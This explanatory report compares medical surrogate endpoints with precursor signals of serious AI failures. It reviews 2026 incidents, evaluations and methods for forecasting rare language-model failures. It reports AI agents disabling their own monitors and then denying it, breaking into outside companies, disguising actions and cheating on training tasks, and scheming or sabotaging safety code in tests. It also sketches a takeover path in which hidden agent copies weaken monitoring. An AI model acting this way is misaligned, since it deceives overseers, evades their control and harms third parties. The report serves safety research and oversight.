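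### What regulators accept

The FDA has published a table of acceptable surrogate endpoints since 2018 and updates it every six months. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) reports that the agency uses surrogates for over 100 combinations of disease and patient group. The FDA distinguishes validated surrogates from those that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which can support accelerated approval. Having no breast tumour left at surgery is in the second category, so companies can use it to get accelerated approval, but the FDA requires evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval.

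Regulators often accept surrogates with little evidence that they are linked to the outcome that matters. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates in cancer approvals between 1992 and 2019. About a third were the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, and in these cases the known association with survival was often weak or absent. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* cites a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, 18 had failed to improve overall survival in randomised studies, the effect of another 13 was unknown, and the other 5 had improved it. The 18 may still improve patients' quality of life.

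The most recent count comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which drugs the health service should pay for. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 of NICE's cancer appraisals, which discussed 37 surrogates. Randomised trials supported 11 of them. The appraisals gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6, and also quantified the effect to expect on that outcome for only 2. Some of the other surrogates may have support that the appraisals left out, and the sample covers only cancer drugs.

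Where the appraisals reported correlations between treatment effects, these ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. NICE sets no minimum correlation, but the German agency IQWiG recommends that the lower confidence limit exceed 0.85. This is a strict standard that disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer would narrowly miss, with a lower limit of about 0.82. For 12 of the 37 surrogates, the appraisals offered biological plausibility as support, which would also have supported using extra heartbeats as a surrogate in 1987.

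## Which signals are proposed as precursors of serious AI failures?

AI developers watch their models for warning signs of serious failure, meaning large-scale harm from an AI system's own actions or from someone's misuse of it. The case for these signs rests mostly on plausibility, as it did for extra heartbeats in 1987. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models), gives a rough scale for such harm. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's threshold is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and it applies only to specific types of risk.

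No publicly known event has reached that scale, but about four years without one, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, rule out only rates above roughly 0.75 a year. Even that limit assumes that the models stayed the same, and current models can do far more than those of 2022. There is also no agreed unit for measuring exposure. Queries might suit misuse by the public, while hours of unsupervised work might suit harm that a model causes by itself.

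### Four families of signal

Developers measure dangerous capabilities and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The presumed danger is that someone who wants to cause harm but lacks the expertise could get it from the model. The trial covered only a few volunteers writing plans, so it doesn't show how many people would try this or how many would fail in the laboratory.

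Researchers also put models in invented situations where deception or cheating would benefit them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it was supposed to disclose, in 13% of test runs. Anti-scheming training cut this to 0.4%. These results raise the concern that a model that deceives people in a test could also deceive its developers about something important. But the rate is measured on contrived tasks and depends heavily on how researchers set them up.

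In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that customers get. If the test resembles ordinary use, the rate measured without that software and those instructions could overstate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of more than a hundred.

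Incidents and monitor alerts in real work come closer to the conditions in which serious failures would occur. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that on 3 October 2026 an agent on an internal coding job switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. A monitor is a safety barrier, and removing it makes a later harmful action more likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. Estimating a rate from these cases requires the exposure, which is the number of coding jobs, because two cases in a thousand jobs would be a far higher rate than two in ten million.

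The fourth family consists of signs inside the model or in its written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that text. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Over one training run, the share of cases in which agents communicated without permission stayed about level, while serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not share, rose sharply. Counting all cases without regard to severity would have hidden the change, much as counting fainting and non-fatal heart attacks did in the arrhythmia trial.

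Some of the written record may also be false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

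Developers also look for signs that a model recognises a test, because a model that behaves well only when tested will look safer than it is on every other signal. In the o3 experiments, the training that reduced covert actions also made the model more likely to reason that it was being tested, and such reasoning made covert actions less common. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that this explains part of the improvement.

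A model has already made the opposite mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. Counting how often a model mentions being tested would lump the two mistakes together, although they lead to harm in different ways.

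### Do small faults and serious misbehaviour share a cause?

A warning sign can help predict a disaster without contributing to it if the two share a cause. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and then tested it for other bad behavior.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, which the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The same kind of code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a security class, so the wider misbehaviour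 depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as its flaws.

Other teams reproduced the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even with some very small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that resembles a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers and weakening it reduced them, so it is a good candidate for the shared cause. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

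In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model in a way closer to how developers really train models. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program that fails its tests appear to pass them. The team gave the model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks that allowed them. When the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in unrelated tests. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs.

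Two further results from the same experiments show that a precursor count can mislead. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Because the number of cheats hardly changed, the conversion factor from cheating to wider misbehaviour fell by about the same proportion.

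In all of these experiments, researchers created the narrow fault on purpose and measured the wider misbehaviour with constructed tests. The results show that increasing one surrogate can increase another, but not that normally trained models that cheat more often are more likely to cause serious harm.

The Hugging Face incident is the closest there is to evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for attacking their own environment. But this is a single incident, which OpenAI examined after the fact, and nobody has compared it with cases where cheating rose just as much but no attack followed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour can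 be traced to specific training runs.

The choice of tasks also mattered a great deal. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. A developer that counted incidents per task would get a higher rate from a test with many impossible tasks than from one with few, even if the model were the same.

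### The near misses of 2026

From July 2026, four developers disclosed cases in which their models had acted against real organisations, mostly during tests of hacking ability. All of these are near misses compared with an AI disaster on the scale described in the Californian law, though Hugging Face would reasonably call its own case an accident. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the September case at Anthropic.

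| Public in 2026 | Developer | What happened | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | 8 days |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations | – |
| 5 August | Meta | A model hacked one company | – |
| By 10 September | Anthropic | A fourth case of unauthorised access | – |
| 18 September | Google | A model hacked three companies | about 4 months |
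| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian health statistics portal, with no access to personal data | 98 days |
| 9 October | Anthropic | A model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, who never received it because it was marked as spam | 83 days |
| 23 October | Anthropic | Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and failed | about 3 months |

The disclosures continue into late October, but at least five of the eight cases happened between May and July. Much of the apparent increase in the autumn comes from companies searching old records. People outside the companies brought some cases to light first. Google confirmed its three after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, and Australia's prime minister announced the health portal case.

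Only two of the cases come with a usable exposure. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about 1 in 47,000 (95% interval roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000). This rate would not apply to tests in which the model is known to have internet access. The cases required an environment that was supposed to be closed but wasn't, and the rate among such runs may be far higher. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face case. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, then between 1.3% and 6% used the board. Because these 1,200 agents were influencing each other, they are much closer to one observation than to 1,200.

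The cases at different companies are not independent either. The startup Irregular was running the tests in both the Google and Meta cases, and it said the Meta case involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A single fault in a contractor's set-up can therefore appear as incidents at several developers. Some critics blame the whole series on poor security at the companies.

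Security is probably only part of the explanation, because models behaved very differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. However, the starting point came from Mythos 5's own run, and a model may be more likely to continue in a direction it has already taken.

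The number of precursors depends on the definition. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited outside platforms. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If the precursors are independent, the absence of a disaster rules out conversion factors above about 31% when only the eight cases in the table are counted, and above about 1 in 6,700 when 20,000 incidents are counted. The second limit would be of little use if most of those 20,000 incidents could never have led to a disaster.

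Nobody has a good estimate of the conversion factor from precursors to catastrophes. Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who took part in the independent investigation of the attack, gives a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the path she supposes, agents first keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, then weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models while the company hands over more of its work to them. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. "Halfway" describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved along this path, not the probability that they would complete it. One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks.

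### What was on record before the attack

OpenAI had recorded several earlier events involving the same shared service as the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to get around its lack of internet access. By 13 May, agents were leaving each other messages that nobody had intended them to send. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

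On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, blocked the routes they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet by another route the next day, and the intrusion at Hugging Face followed on 11–13 July. These fixes removed the known precursor but not its causes, which included the impossible tasks and the agents' tendency to look for ways around them.

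Staff saw three of these events as they happened, so calling them warnings does not depend on hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes, with the benefit of hindsight, that some "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was, so part of the failure, as with the Davis-Besse valve, was that information did not reach the people who needed it.

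The findings about training depend more on hindsight. OpenAI improved its search methods and then discovered the rise in cheating by searching old records for behaviour it already knew to be important. It is also unclear how often alerts like the one on 27 June occur without a serious failure following. Staff could easily stop the test each time if there were one such alert a month, but if there were a hundred a day, they would need a way to tell which mattered. Cotra follows the subject closely, yet she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, so the cheating that was already public had not enabled her to anticipate the scale.

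### What companies have to report

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

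Most of the 2026 cases would probably fall below this bar, since nobody has reported a death or injury from them. The agent that removed its monitor and denied doing so might qualify under the deception clause, but the company would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased. A plant supervisor similarly has to decide whether a dropped wrench "could reasonably" have killed someone.

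*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year, so outsiders will not be able to match an incident to a model or calculate an incident rate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

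The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model is placed on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

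In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released in November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A deadline helps only once a company knows that something has happened, and Anthropic found its first three cases by going back through old runs. Even with a complete list of incidents, estimating a rate would require the number of agent runs and a record of which safeguards were switched on.

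## Can rare language-model failures be forecast from a smaller test?

Incident reports come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model, so the developer has to rely on tests, which are tiny compared with real use. Suppose one query in a million gets a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including such a query, while a billion queries would include about a thousand. A 1,000-query test with no dangerous answers rules out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3 million failures per billion queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in use.

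### Elicitation probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a query $x$ is the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour:

$$p(x) = P(\text{answer to } x \text{ shows the behaviour}).$$

If one query has an elicitation probability $p$ of 1 in 1,000 and another has a $p$ of 1 in a billion, both will almost certainly look safe after one answer each. Measuring the probabilities reveals the difference, even if the test never produced a failure. A refused query with a non-zero $p$ is a near miss, and $p$ is its conversion factor, the chance that another attempt ends in failure. A developer can run the same query ten thousand times to see how often the model fails, whereas traffic engineers can't replay a near-crash to see how often it ends in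 a crash.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When each question was sampled 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. Another model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and even rare errors could inflate these percentages. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of questions would have at least one flagged answer even if none of the answers were harmful.

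### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries. They first convert each probability to an elicitation score (all logarithms here are natural):

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

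The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

This is the exponential tail that traffic researchers get when the shape parameter is 0. Jones and colleagues assume this value instead of estimating it, which avoids the main source of uncertainty in the crash forecasts. They support the assumption with extreme value theory and an analogy to training, where a model's average error falls as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more queries in search of the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so the analogy makes the straight line plausible without proving it.

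Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The formula printed in the paper has $\log n - b$ instead, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version with the plus sign. The forecast probability is then $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

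Jones and colleagues find $a$ and $b$ by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test with ordinary least squares. In a test of $m$ queries, they estimate that a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of queries score above the $i$-th highest score.

Under the formula, $-\log p$ for the worst query also shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast is that each further tenfold increase will again reduce it to two thirds.

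| Queries | $-\log p$ of the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

Here $a$ is −5.68 and $b$ is −19.5. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99% instead of 0.2%.

The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%. Using ten points instead of two helps, but even if the tail is perfectly straight, the slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives forecasts of about 0.5% to 4% for 100,000 queries and 16% to 70% for a billion.

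Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three risks:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, which is 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has a probability above 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries gets a bad answer when each is answered once, or $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$. For 100,000 queries in the example it is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk, because many queries are nearly as bad as the worst one.

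### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each, all meant to get dangerous information out of a model. They divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test.

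The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the baseline 72%. The baseline's normal distribution has a thinner tail than an exponential one, so it tends to underestimate how common the worst queries are. The straight-line method's forecasts are too high on average because, as Schwarzer and Niekum explain, the usual way of assigning a rarity to each of the top scores makes them seem slightly more common than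 they are.

More test queries helped the straight-line method much more than the baseline. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Test queries | Deployment queries | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the straight line was no better than the baseline. Oddly, the errors are smaller for the longer extrapolation. This may be chance, because 100,000 queries provide only one deployment set of 90,000 for each model and topic.

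The method's advantage over the baseline was larger for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 3.7. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 test queries for up to 500,000 deployment queries, the average errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. For questions on which no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. For averages over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally good. As the researchers say, a model's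 answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

### Keywords in place of harm

Most of the chemical and biological results measure harmful answers indirectly. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model, or the probability of one keyword in that sentence, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. The probability of a fixed sentence excludes every other way of giving the same instructions.

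"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a target keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be as bad as the worst in the test. When the highest probability for any query was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time. This hit rate doesn't measure how many of the method's warnings would be false alarms.

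A keyword count of full answers includes harmless ones, such as a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners. Even a perfect measure of harmful answers would not show whether someone uses them to hurt people.

### When the test queries are the wrong kind

The forecast assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. A developer can make the test more realistic by drawing it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this with ChatGPT traffic, but its sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents and software that calls the model directly.

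Even a fair sample can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the model's answer starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 test prompts to a deployment set of only 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

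The difference from the 34% underestimates at Anthropic may come from the queries. One model wrote all of Anthropic's queries on a given topic from one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than prompts from real users. If one prompt in 300 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 44 prompts will probably contain none, and a deployment of 900 will almost certainly contain at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Distracted drivers cause the same problem for crash forecasts.

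Small changes in wording can also change how likely a model is to answer a harmful question. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewrite raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would answer a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one wording of each question may therefore miss one that gets a harmful answer.

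Angell and colleagues used the measured probabilities of 30% of these rewrites to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. This was fairly easy because the deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the test set. The researchers also seem to have split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question in the deployment set would also have appeared in the test set in different wording.

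Jones and colleagues also never tested an extrapolation longer than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating a billion queries. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. It would extend if the tail stays straight, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far on that scale as the longest extrapolation they tested.

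### Estimating instead of extrapolating

Other researchers try to measure the rare failure directly by making it more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low-probability estimation as estimating

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ the model and $C$ a test for the behaviour. The model always gives its most likely output, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. Jones and colleagues instead ask how likely the worst single input is to produce a failure.

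Wu and Hilton used very small models with one to four layers, and the rare event was the model producing one particular token (a word or part of a word). They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and found the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ in which the failure is common, then corrects for how much more often $q$ produces each input than the real distribution $p$ does:

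$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

If a failing input is 1,000 times as common under $q$, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. But this works only if the search finds failing inputs, so Wu and Hilton also tested methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One method splits the activity into two parts, assumes they are independent, and combines every first part with every second part to turn 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. The same independence assumption fails in reactors when a single cause disables two barriers.

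Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and they acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single bad token. The harms people worry about involve long answers or actions in the outside world. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the single-token setting and works with the model's internal activity.

Angell and colleagues extend importance sampling to whole answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the difference. Their method matched the results of plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, plain sampling would find no failures in 500 answers 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internal workings,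 which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the model with an unsafe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. On one small model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. They also note that the straight line in Jones and colleagues' data may mostly describe how harmful the prompts in a collection are, rather than how the model behaves in a given situation. If so, a line fitted to one collection of prompts would predict poorly for another.

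*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. The method approaches the event in steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities, as in an event tree. The researchers used it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers, with as few as 200 queries. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because a mathematical procedure generates the prompts.

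### Agents

These methods are harder to apply to agents, which may take hundreds of steps and change their surroundings. Angell and colleagues leave agents to future work. Schwarzer and Niekum come closest, with a simple simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. They trained the agent to fit the forecast rather than improving the forecast itself, and this reduced the squared error 14-fold. The same training reduced the error about 60-fold in a language model that had to keep a password secret, and the highest chance of a leak also fell sharply.

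Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that training a model to make its own risk forecast accurate could also make the risk score a worse measure of danger. Their score covered only the first token of the answer, so the model could have learned to leak the password later instead. They checked 8,064 longer answers from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the same model before training. The largest model they trained has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

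When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 test, the model resumed its attack 83% of the time. That rate is in effect an elicitation probability for an agent from one fixed starting point. A forecast would need such measurements from many starting points, chosen to resemble real work. At 100 runs each, 1,000 starting points would take 100,000 agent runs, and most probabilities below 1% would still be measured as zero.

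The forecast also assumes that queries are independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not act independently. Measuring each agent's behaviour separately would not have shown how likely they were to act together.

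## How could a precursor signal be shown to predict serious AI misbehaviour?

Predictive validity is how well a signal measured beforehand forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for. Even a perfect forecast of how often a model will give dangerous answers does not show whether such answers are associated with serious harm. To demonstrate predictive validity, researchers have to define the outcome in advance, measure the signal before the outcome occurs and write down a forecast that could turn out wrong. The forecast also has to be more accurate than one based on simple predictors, such as how many people use a model and how capable it is.

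A useless signal can look good if it tracks a simple predictor of incidents, such as how much a model is used or how capable it is. At the same incident rate, a model with ten times as much use will have about ten times as many incidents, just as bigger mines have more deaths. Developers also tend to run hacking tests on their most capable models, so any signal that rises with capability will seem to predict break-ins during those tests.

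According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on benchmarks (standard tests) alone does not reliably predict how models behave in the real world. Nobody has shown that a precursor signal predicts harm on the scale covered by California's law, because no such harm is publicly known to have occurred. Studies so far have tested signals against milder outcomes or faults that researchers created themselves.

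### What a dozen models can show

Suppose developers have released 12 models and one of them later causes a serious incident. A useless signal has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking that model highest. If two models cause incidents, a useless signal has a 1 in 66 chance of ranking them as the top two, because there are 66 ways to pick two models from 12. Such a ranking is weaker evidence if people tried many signals. Among 20 useless, independent signals, the chance that at least one ranks both models highest is $1-(65/66)^{20}$, or about 26%.

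| Models with an incident, out of 12 | Chance that one useless signal ranks them all at the top | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 12 | 82% |
| 2 | 1 in 66 | 26% |
| 3 | 1 in 220 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in 495 | 4% |

It takes four incidents to get below the usual 5%, and then only if the signal ranks every model perfectly.

Real signals are correlated. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, in categories such as honesty and safety, and found that one general factor explains much of the variation. Testing correlated signals gives fewer chances of a lucky match with incidents than testing independent ones. But if one of them does predict incidents, most of the others will seem to as well, and researchers can't tell which would keep predicting them after a developer acted on it.

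### When the alarm is usually wrong

Counting runs instead of models gives much larger numbers, but a rare fault produces mostly false alarms. An alarm's sensitivity $s$ is the share of faulty runs that set it off, and its specificity $c$ is the share of sound runs that do not. If a fraction $f$ of runs are faulty, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s f}{s f + (1-c)(1-f)}.$$

An alarm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used to detect a fault that occurs in 1 run of 10,000, would catch 90 of the 100 faults expected in a million runs. It would also go off in about 50,000 runs without a fault, so about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take about 8,000 hours.

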